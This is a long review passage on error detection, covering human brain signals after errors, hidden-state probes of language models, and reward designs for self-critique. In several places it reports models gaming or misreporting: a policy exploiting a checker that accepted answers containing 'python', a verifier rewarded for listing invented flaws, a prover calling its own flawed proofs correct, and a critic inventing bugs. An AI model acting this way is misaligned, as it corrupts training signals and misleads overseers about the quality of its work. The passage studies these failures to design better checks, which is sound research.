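Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, recorded both signals in 12 students during the eye-movement task. The students pressed a button about a second after the spot appeared if they thought they had looked towards it. The early signal was sizeable whether or not they noticed the error, but the later signal was much stronger when they did. People often slow down after an error, but the students showed no sign of doing so after errors they hadn't noticed.

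The button press came late enough that a student could have briefly noticed an error and then forgotten it. Dumsky and colleagues also cite later experiments that disagree about the early signal, with some finding it was stronger after errors people reported and others finding no difference. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* calls it a "prevailing dogma" that the brain registers errors we are unaware of.

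The early signal seems to depend on what a person believes is the right response. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe a study by Scheffers and Coles in which people identified faint letters and rated their confidence. The signal was large after correct answers that people felt sure were wrong, and small after wrong answers they felt sure were right. Other researchers found the signal after slips but not after mistakes. This fits Norman's account, in which people detect a slip by comparing the action with the intention.

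People can become aware of an error without the early signal. Dumsky and colleagues asked people to identify a letter surrounded by other letters, which always called for a different key. In a third of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the central letter, so participants couldn't know the right answer, but they knew that pressing the key for the surrounding letters was always wrong. Most of the 33 participants could report these errors. In the main analysis, the errors produced the later signal but not the early one.

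The later signal is therefore at least partly independent of the early one. The early signal seems to come from comparing the response with the right one, while the later signal can draw on any evidence of an error, including a rule about which answers must be wrong.

### Typists who trust the screen

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated these kinds of evidence in a 2010 study of skilled typists. As they typed, a computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The typists then reported whether they had made an error.

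The typists usually believed the screen, taking credit for words the computer had corrected and blame for errors it had inserted. But their typing speed depended on what they had actually typed. They slowed down after their own errors, even when the screen showed the right word, and didn't slow down after inserted ones.

Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors, one based on keystrokes and the other on the screen. Unlike the students in the eye-movement task, the typists slowed down after errors they didn't report. The keystroke-based detection helped them control their typing, but it had little influence on their reports when the screen contradicted it.

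### Reading a signal with a probe

Researchers look for a comparable signal in a language model by training a probe on its hidden states. This usually takes four steps:

1. The model solves a set of problems, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The researchers record the model's hidden state at a chosen point in each solution, such as the last token.
3. They fit a set of weights that turns each hidden state into a probability that the answer is wrong.
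4. They apply the same weights to solutions of new problems and measure how well the results separate right answers from wrong ones.

A common choice for the third step is logistic regression:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

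The fourth step matters because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so with only 100 solutions, some set of weights will separate right from wrong by chance. The new problems must also be unrelated to the training problems. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that some earlier results on the same model were too high because material from the same source item appeared in both the training and test data.

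### A probe with an AUROC of 0.95

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 100 mathematics problems. The table shows how well different signals identified wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 200 other problems.

| Signal | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.82 |
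| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.72 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.67 |

On a 5-point scale, the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. These ratings distinguished correct from wrong solutions better than guessing would (AUROC 0.67), but a user would learn little from them.

The 0.95 is the best result on new problems; the other four models tested on them scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.98, but on repeated splits of the 100 training problems, and the same splits were used to choose which layer to read. The smallest model scored 0.92 this way but only 0.72 on new problems. Oddly, the 72B model solved only 33 percent of the problems, while the 3B model solved 53 percent. Something other than mathematical ability, such as a limit on the length of solutions, may have affected which answers counted as wrong.

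Yuan and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.79 using only the first step of a solution, on a set of 89 solutions. Using the whole solution gave 0.80 on the same set, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.95 doesn't mean that the signal grew as the model reasoned.

A classifier that used the words of the first step scored only 0.59, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. But that classifier only weighs words and short phrases, and a better reader might find more evidence in the same text.

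### Attempts to repair answers with the signal

If the model uses the signal the probe detects to judge its work, changing that signal might improve its answers. Yuan and colleagues first subtracted the probe's error pattern from the hidden states as the model wrote. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53 percent to at most 56 percent, but fell to 47 percent at the highest subtraction strength. A 7B model's accuracy rose from 60 percent to at most 64 percent.

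Yuan and colleagues also replaced a model's hidden states with ones from a correct solution to the same problem, or mixed the two. An equal mixture reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero because the output became incoherent. They treat this as the strongest evidence that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But an intervention that makes the output incoherent can't show whether the signal normally influences the model's reasoning.

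Asking the 3B model to revise its answers was also a poor test of the error signal, because the model was so bad at correcting them that a better signal couldn't have helped much. Revising every answer lowered its accuracy from 60 to 57 percent. Revising only the wrong answers, which requires a perfect detector, raised it to just 61 percent. Since 40 percent of the answers had been wrong, a gain of one percentage point means that the model fixed only about 2.5 percent of them.

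The failures show that these particular changes didn't repair these models' answers, but they don't show that error signals have no effect. Changing hidden states can affect correction in other settings, as Tsui's shift along the conversational-role direction did. Lindsey's prefill experiment also showed that earlier hidden states can influence whether a model disowns a prefilled word.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

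Reasoning models sometimes write a wrong calculation, never correct it in their reasoning, and still give the right final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues studied this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) by placing an arithmetic error at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The injected reasoning contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. The model then subtracts 6 from 16 and concludes that she earns $20. But in its final answer, it adds 3 and 4 correctly and gives $18.

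On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer but left their reasoning uncorrected in 55 to 77 percent of cases, and corrected the reasoning in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning more often, in 43 percent of cases, and corrected only its final answer in 20 percent.

Phan and colleagues call this a hidden ability to detect errors, and they tested two other explanations. To test whether the models had memorised the answers to a public set of problems, they used new versions with different names and numbers, and the R1 models still recovered at least 68 percent of the time. To test whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the original problem again, they removed the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The R1 models still recovered in 41 to 67 percent of cases.

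A third explanation is that the model corrects the error without detecting it, as with the late eye movement. The faulty reasoning about Janet's eggs still contains the numbers 3 and 4. A model that summarises it has to write their sum again, and may get 7 this time without having detected that the earlier sum was wrong. This explanation also fits the finding that the recovery rate for the largest R1 model rose from 74 to 80 percent when the experimenters ended the reasoning right after the error, before it could affect later steps.

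This kind of recovery was much rarer with the models' own errors. When nobody injected an error, the models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9 percent of all cases. That percentage is low partly because most of the reasoning was correct and left nothing to recover from. On the grade-school problems, the models recovered in about 5 to 11 percent of the cases where their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. The smallest R1 model, for example, reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5 percent of all cases and recovered in 1.9 percent of all cases, or about 11 percent of those with a wrong conclusion.

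The difference makes sense if models recover by redoing the calculation, since a model is more likely to repeat its own error than to make one like 3 + 4 = 6.

### Recognising errors or hard questions

A probe can predict wrong answers without detecting any errors. Similarly, a teacher who sees only the questions on an exam can often predict correctly that students will do worse on the hard ones, but she can't tell which of two students got a particular question wrong.

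*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) shows how much problem difficulty can contribute to a probe's score. A probe that read Qwen3-8B's hidden states after four tokens of reasoning predicted whether the model would solve a problem with an AUROC of 0.84. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1 percent of the easy ones and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. At those rates, predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would give an AUROC of about 0.77 without reading any of the model's reasoning.

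Within each group, David's probe scored lower, at 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Even these scores may partly reflect difficulty, since problems within each group still vary in difficulty. The model also had only 512 tokens for each solution, so the probe may sometimes have predicted that the model would run out of tokens.

The fairest comparison is between right and wrong answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared error scores on the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. For the 3B model, there were 18 such problems. The probe gave wrong solutions an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. For a 14B model, the difference was only 0.13 standard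 deviations. For the reasoning model, right solutions had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, though this comparison used just 14 problems.

The probe also did poorly at choosing among 12 attempts at the same problem. Its choice was right 62 percent of the time for the 3B model, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the problems. A probe that mainly recognised hard questions would produce this pattern, scoring well across questions but struggling to choose between answers to the same question.

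Kirin tested the difficulty explanation most carefully. The study, first released in July 2026 and since rewritten, uses a 2.6-billion-parameter model called Ouro-RLTT, which runs each token through the same layers four times. The model answered multiple-choice logic questions with three options. Kirin's probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then.

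On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 more questions and added simple facts about each one, such as its length and number of logical steps.

| Information used, second set | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
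| All of these | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Information about the question was thus about as useful as the hidden states, and it is unclear whether the hidden states added anything, because the interval includes zero.

But the probe also ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74 percent of 73 pairs of answers to the same question (interval 64 to 83 percent). The token probabilities and question facts did so in only 52 percent. Difficulty can't explain this result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

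The probe may have recognised that the model was rushing to an answer, which is a warning sign but not an error. In most of the pairs, the wrong response stated its answer earlier than the right one. In a later analysis of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong response answered first, but only 52 percent otherwise. A simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the information was also in the text. With grade-school mathematics and with a related model, the probe's results were too close to chance to show an effect.

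Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much a probe adds to the other available signals. For two models answering computer security questions, they first combined the question, the answer, token probabilities, stated confidence where available, and agreement among repeated answers, and then added the hidden states. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

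| Task | Hidden states alone | Other information | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling catalogue codes | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.808 |

In the recall task, hidden states predicted errors well but added only 0.004 to the score, because the other information was already so good that there was little room to improve. The task also counted a code as correct if it existed in the catalogue, even if it was the wrong code for the question. In multiple choice, hidden states added 0.039, reducing the number of wrongly ranked pairs from about 23 to 19 in every 100. This gain is much smaller than the score for hidden states alone would suggest.

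### When a signal is useful

A developer can use a signal even if the model doesn't. Kirin tried accepting only the 70 percent of answers rated highest by a probe that read all the reasoning before the final answer line. That reasoning often included the answer itself. The accepted answers were right 92.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent when the choice used only features such as length and token probabilities. The early probe, which read only 48 tokens, added nothing measurable once four finished answers were available to compare. Its main advantage would be identifying a bad attempt before the model finishes it.

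To flag a model's errors, a developer needs a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question, adds to information that is easier to get, and raises few false alarms. Even with an AUROC of 0.74, most of the answers a checker flags can be right. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would catch about 23 percent of errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, it would flag about 12 wrong answers and 48 right ones.

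To claim that the model uses the signal, researchers also have to show that changing it changes how the model checks its work. Phan and colleagues have some evidence of this. They computed the average difference between hidden states from final answers that recovered from an injected error and those from ordinary correct runs. They then asked models to find the first wrong step in other solutions, or state that there was none. Adding this difference raised the overall accuracy of all four models by about 2 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy.

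The pattern improved overall accuracy, which suggests it did more than make the models more likely to reject any solution, since that alone would have raised hits and false alarms together. One model did reject slightly more correct solutions. The gains were small when the models solved ordinary problems without injected errors, and on several sets of problems accuracy didn't improve at all.

A stricter test would use a model's own right and wrong answers to the same questions. The experimenters would change the signal in each answer and ask the model whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they would also make random changes of the same size. If weakening the signal made the model approve more of its wrong answers, and strengthening it made the model reject more of its right ones, the model's judgments would depend on that signal. If the judgments stayed the same, the probe might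 still be useful to a developer, but there would be no reason to think the model was using what the probe had found.

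## Training models to criticise their own work

Training can probably remove some causes of missed errors more easily than others. Fine-tuning on 5,306 correction traces showed that a model can learn to interrupt itself. It might also learn to rate its own code as strictly as another model's, or to report an error signal it already computes. But practising criticism won't give it factual knowledge it lacks.

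Developers mostly use imitation and reinforcement learning to train models to criticise their own work. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce example texts. In reinforcement learning, it writes several responses, a program or another model gives each a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

### Early critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI began by training language models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). One of the summarised stories was about a quiet king who turned out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom and mistakenly left out the game.

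The same models also learned to judge whether a summary had any flaw, so the experimenters could test whether a model could explain the flaws it detected. The model wrote two answers to each question. The experimenters picked the answer the model judged less likely to be flawed. Separately, they picked an answer using the model's critiques, with a person deciding which critiques were valid and how serious they were.

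For summaries and a type of logic puzzle, using the model's judgments to choose between answers gave better results than using its critiques, so the model probably used information in its judgments that it left out of its critiques. Using the critiques gave better results for six-digit addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries was about as large in bigger models as in smaller ones.

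This resembles an unreported error signal, but the missing information may not be about an error. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise from the style who wrote a summary, and expect flaws because that person's summaries often have them.

OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the main steps:

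1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
2. They ranked several critiques of the altered code.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to check the critiques against. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural ones.

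CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more nonexistent bugs than they did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by adding a bonus for each passage a critique singled out, but they didn't know which balance would be best.

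The planted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to spot than ChatGPT's natural errors in the test, which a person had already caught once. CriticGPT always reviewed code that someone gave it, so its training improved its search for errors but did not address leniency toward its own work.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems and then revise its answers. They built two sets of training examples from the results. One set kept only the cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

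| Training | First try right | Second try right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

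Adding examples of right answers that stayed right nearly stopped the first method from making right answers wrong, but it halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With the second method, adding these examples left the model correcting nothing. Kumar and colleagues call this collapse. The model learns to write the best first answer it can and then make no real revision, which is safe if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

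A second problem with imitation was that the wrong answers in the examples came from the model before training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of those old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Corrections of another model's errors would probably transfer no better, since those errors may differ even more from the model's own.

Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current answers. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second answer while its first answers stay close to those of the original model, so that training doesn't improve only the first answer. In the second stage, the model is trained on both answers, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. *ReCrit* (2026) has a similar aim and rewards the change between the two answers instead of the final answer alone.

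Before SCoRe training, revising its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After training, revision raised accuracy by about 4 points, an improvement of 15.6. The model never had to say whether its first answer was correct, so this gain could come from detecting errors or from solving the problem better the second time.

### A reward for finding flaws

One would expect a critic to invent bugs, as CriticGPT does, if it were rewarded for each flaw it found and not penalised for false alarms.

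Suppose a critic reads 100 solutions, 20 of which are wrong, and for each one either reports a flaw or passes it. Ten solutions look bad, and nine of those are wrong. Another 20 look doubtful, and eight of those are wrong. The other 70 look fine, but three of those are wrong. The critic earns 1 point for each real flaw it reports, and the last four columns show its total when the penalty for each false alarm is 0, 0.5, 1 or 10 points.

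| What the critic flags | Real flaws | False alarms | Cost 0 | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1 | Cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 20 | 80 | 20 | −20 | −60 | −780 |
| Bad and doubtful | 17 | 13 | 17 | 10.5 | 4 | −113 |
| Bad only | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the critic's best policy is to report an error in every solution, including the 80 correct ones. At a penalty of 0.5, it does better to pass the solutions that look fine, and at a penalty of 1, to pass the doubtful ones too. At a penalty of 10, its best policy is to report nothing.

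In general, if a solution has a probability p of being wrong and a false alarm costs k, then

expected reward for flagging = p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The penalty sets how sure the critic must be before it reports a flaw, but it doesn't make the critic better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The best value of k depends on what happens after the critic flags a solution. If rewriting repairs four-fifths of flagged wrong answers and spoils half of flagged right ones, as in the net-change example at the start, a false alarm does 0.625 times as much harm as a correct flag does good (0.5/0.8). The critic should then flag any solution with more than a 38 percent chance of being wrong, which includes the doubtful group.

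*ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, uses a reward of this kind. Its critic gives each answer a score s, which we assume runs from 0 to 1. The critic earns 1 − s if the answer is wrong and loses 1 − s if it is right, so a score of 0 corresponds to a flag with k = 1. If p is the probability that the answer is wrong, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(1 − s), which is highest at a score of 0 when p is above one half and at a score of 1 when p is below it. This part of the reward therefore trains the critic to give scores of 0 or 1, even when it is only 60 percent sure.

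Putting too much weight on avoiding false claims can also make a model less helpful. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), one customer-support model was rewarded only for the share of its claims that the evidence supported. It made fewer unsupported claims, but it also gave fewer written answers and met customers' requests less often than a model that was also rewarded for how much of the needed information it gave.

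### Verdicts on a model's own solutions

A developer can apply such a reward to the model's own work if a program knows the right answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this with three small versions of Qwen2.5. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.
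2. A program compared the final answers with the answer key.
3. The experimenters removed malformed solutions and every problem the model had got wrong all eight times. From the rest, they selected 128 solutions to a variety of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model judged whether each solution was correct, and earned a reward only if its verdict was right.

Because the split is even, a model that always approves or always rejects its own work earns only half the possible reward. The method therefore discourages both leniency and needless suspicion. According to *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one version of an earlier method, S²R, also rewarded the model's verdicts on its own solutions, but S²R trained the model to try again after a negative verdict. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for solving problems.

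They compared this with ordinary training, in which the model earns a reward for each right answer. The table shows the models' average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems and their accuracy in judging solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
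| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They wrote shorter solutions, and the 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with better judgment wastes less text on checks that change nothing.

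The effect on judging was less consistent. It was large for the smallest model, but for the 7B model, training to solve helped almost as much as training to judge. The scores also combine results on right and wrong solutions, so they don't show whether the models missed fewer errors or raised fewer false alarms.

Another test gave the 7B model partial solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model recovered from them more often after training to judge solutions than after training to solve problems. The 7B model had not made these mistakes itself, so a result from the 1.5B model is better evidence about how models handle their own errors. The 1.5B model's verdicts on its own solutions improved when it trained to judge but not when it trained to solve.

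The selection in the third step limits what the method can fix. It excludes problems that the model gets wrong eight times out of eight, which the model may lack the knowledge to solve. The model therefore practises only on errors that it sometimes avoids.

The even split in training could also cause false alarms when the model is used. Suppose that in training, where half of the solutions were wrong, solutions with certain signs of error were wrong 60 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of solutions are wrong in use, solutions with the same signs will be wrong only about 7 percent of the time. A model that still flags them will mostly be flagging correct work.

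### Checking that the reported flaw exists

A critic rewarded for reaching the right verdict doesn't need the right reason. It could reject the pen sum that ends in 152 by claiming that "the 40 loose pens should be 50", and get the same reward as a critic that found the error in the multiplication.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem while training a verifier, a model that checks mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors, or 0 if it was fatally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found in a proof and gave its own score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts', so it could earn the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it had invented the flaws it listed.

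Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward. The verifier now gets little reward for reporting invented flaws, even if its score is right. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker also supplied these quality ratings, so part of the rise could reflect the kind of report it tends to rate highly.

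Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to help train a model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The model had started as a copy of the verifier, so it seems more likely that it was too lenient than that it couldn't recognise the flaws, though learning to write proofs may have weakened its ability to check them.

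To correct it, they rewarded the model for both the proof and the assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment

The verifier supplies the proof score, and the accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the distance between the self-score and the verifier's score. If the assessment is otherwise sound, a complete proof that the model scores as complete earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model scores it as fatally flawed and nothing if the model scores it as complete. The model can therefore gain by reporting an error, but it gains far more by fixing the error before finishing.

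This reward penalises unjustified confidence and unjustified doubt equally. A model choosing only between self-scores of 1 and 0 does best to call its proof complete whenever it thinks the chance that it is complete is above one half. A developer who considers false claims of success worse than needless doubt would have to penalise false claims more.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a single model that wrote and checked its own proofs over repeated rounds, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as judged by human experts. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. Shao and colleagues don't separate the effect of rewarding honest self-assessment from the effects of a stronger proof writer and the large amount of computation.

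### Critics trained alongside the writer

Even a correct critique may not help the model that has to act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but that these critiques helped the same writer model only slightly more than those from smaller critics. Larger writers made better use of the same critique than smaller ones did.

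Kim and colleagues therefore trained a critic for one particular writer. Both started as the same model, Qwen3-8B. The training repeated two steps for three rounds:

1. The writer produced a text, the critic wrote four critiques of it, and the writer revised the text once for each critique. A much larger judge, gpt-oss-120B, gave each critique a reward from 1 to 10, and the critic learned to write more like the ones with the highest rewards.
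2. The updated critic commented on new texts and the writer revised them. The writer then trained on pairs of drafts and better revisions, so that it became more likely to produce something like the revision at once.

In the first step, the judge considered whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether the text improved in that respect. This kept the critic from getting credit for an improvement the writer would have made anyway.

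A test run before the writer was trained showed that this risk is real. All the revisions started from the same drafts, which scored an average of 72.33 out of 100 on the WritingBench benchmark.

| What the writer received | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| No critique | +0.97 |
| A general critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

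About a third of the gain came with revision alone, and the rest depended on a critique that fitted the text.

After training, the writer's new drafts scored 75.96 if the critic had trained once, and 76.72 if critic and writer had trained in turns. The score was 75.63 when the critic was rewarded only for the quality of the revision, and 75.18 when it was rewarded only for the quality of the critique. These differences are small, but three human judges also preferred the writer that had trained in turns with its critic. By majority vote, they chose its text for 36 prompts and the other writer's for 5, with 8 ties.

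A critic trained as a separate copy may be somewhat less lenient, since it never sees the text as its own earlier turn, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiment shows that the critic gave useful advice. It doesn't show that the critic found a larger share of the errors, because creative writing has no answer key to check against.

### A model's own preferences as the reward

Some methods don't use the larger judge. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model from before training to judge the stories the model writes during training. The judge compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story that beats five of seven others receives a reward of 5/7 for that criterion. Every 100 training steps, the method adds a new criterion, which receives half of the total weight.

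Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. The method also improved answers to health questions. It relies on the generation-verification gap, in that the frozen model can pick out better stories than it usually writes.

This method trains a model to write stories but doesn't train it to criticise them. The judge stays the same throughout training and doesn't have to identify what is wrong with the losing story. Even if all the stories shared a flaw, every comparison would still produce a winner.

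Motwani and colleagues also found that when they trained the model on a fixed list of criteria with an absolute score for each story, its reward kept rising but its stories showed no consistent improvement over the original model's. When they trained it on just one criterion, its stories kept improving by that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Changing the criteria before this happened kept the model from concentrating on any one of them.

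A judge's reward can also use the probabilities that the judge gives to different scores. Ordinarily, the judge writes a single score, and two attempts often tie. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score other models' attempts at computer tasks, and averaged up to 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 15 a probability of 60 percent and 10 a probability of 40 percent, the attempt receives 13.

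When the ranking used 20 possible scores instead of only the most likely one, the successful attempt ranked higher in 77.5 percent of pairs, up from 73.1 percent. The judge had therefore computed some useful information that its written score left out, and using it required no retraining. In a test on mathematics, adding such scores to the reward let Qwen3-8B learn from about a tenth fewer samples. This method addresses unreported signals more directly than the other methods, but Kwok and colleagues used it to rank finished attempts, not to locate errors in them.

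### What to train on and what to test

These results support five recommendations, some with better evidence than others.

Experiments have directly tested whether it helps to train on a model's own current errors. Kumar and colleagues' model got worse at correcting its new answers as it got better at correcting its old ones. Kim and colleagues found that a critic trained with the target writer raised that writer's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.29 for a critic trained with a different model. Where nobody has an answer key, injected errors can still be a useful substitute for a model's own, as CriticGPT's planted bugs were.

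A critic can also become outdated. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, cites one checker whose hit rate fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models it checked got stronger. Its false-alarm rate was 0.6 percent on the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent on the hardest.

Adding correct work to the training examples in Kumar and colleagues' first method cut the share of problems where revision spoiled a right answer from 19.6 to 2.2 percent. But their other method repaired no wrong answers even with correct examples, so training also has to reward successful repairs enough for the model to attempt them.

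The case for rewarding detection separately from repair rests partly on inference. Chen and colleagues showed that a reward for verdicts alone can improve judgment, and Kim and colleagues' critic did slightly better when its reward depended on both the critique and the revision. Neither experiment compared separate and combined rewards by hit rate, false-alarm rate and repair success on a model's own errors. The reason to expect a benefit is that, when only the final answer is rewarded, a model that found its error gets the same reward as one that guessed again and was right.

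The advice that developers should evaluate trained critics on the critics' own work is also an inference. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 was lenient only toward its own code, but they didn't test a model trained to criticise itself. A good test would show the model its own right and wrong answers, both as its earlier turn in a conversation and in a fresh session, and measure how often it catches the wrong answers and wrongly flags the right ones in each setting.

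A critic needs outside evidence when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that internal feedback can't identify information the model is missing. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) partly confirms this with training results. A reward from a judge model worked as well as an answer key on a full set of mathematics problems, but less well on the hard problems that the model mostly failed.

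Grading against an answer key also has a weakness on hard problems. The model failed all eight attempts at 823 of the 5,584 problems, so every attempt scored zero and the model had nothing to learn from those problems. A judge that reads the steps can still reward an attempt that was nearly right.

A critic who has the right answer still has to work out where a solution went wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares two ways of using a reference answer. When a model only scored each token of a faulty solution, the scores were little help in finding where the reasoning had failed, but the same model could locate and explain the error when it wrote a critique.

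Outside evidence can also come from a new test. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that built a model to bet on fights. An agent assigned to criticise the model tested it on fights from 2015 that weren't in its training data, and found that the model lost money. Its earlier profits had come only from tests on its training data. Rereading those earlier results might not have revealed the problem.

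### When the judge shares the model's errors

The main objection to using a model's own judgment as a reward is that it may reinforce errors instead of removing them. If a model has learned that 6 × 17 = 112, it will approve solutions that give this answer and reject those that give the correct one, 102. Training on these verdicts makes the model repeat the error more consistently.

*RLVP* (2026) gives an example of a shared blind spot. Agents were supposed to read a file before overwriting it, but a critic built from the same model almost never noticed when an agent broke this rule, even when the critic was given the rules. Larger critics did no better. Where the critic could detect violations, it was useful for finding them afterwards but failed as a reward during training.

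One reply is that training can tolerate many wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 40 percent of the questions had reversed rewards. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct.

But a model's blind spots are not random, as those errors were. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6. If a model and its judge shared a false belief, the reward would also be wrong in the same way every time, so the reply applies only to occasional misjudgments.

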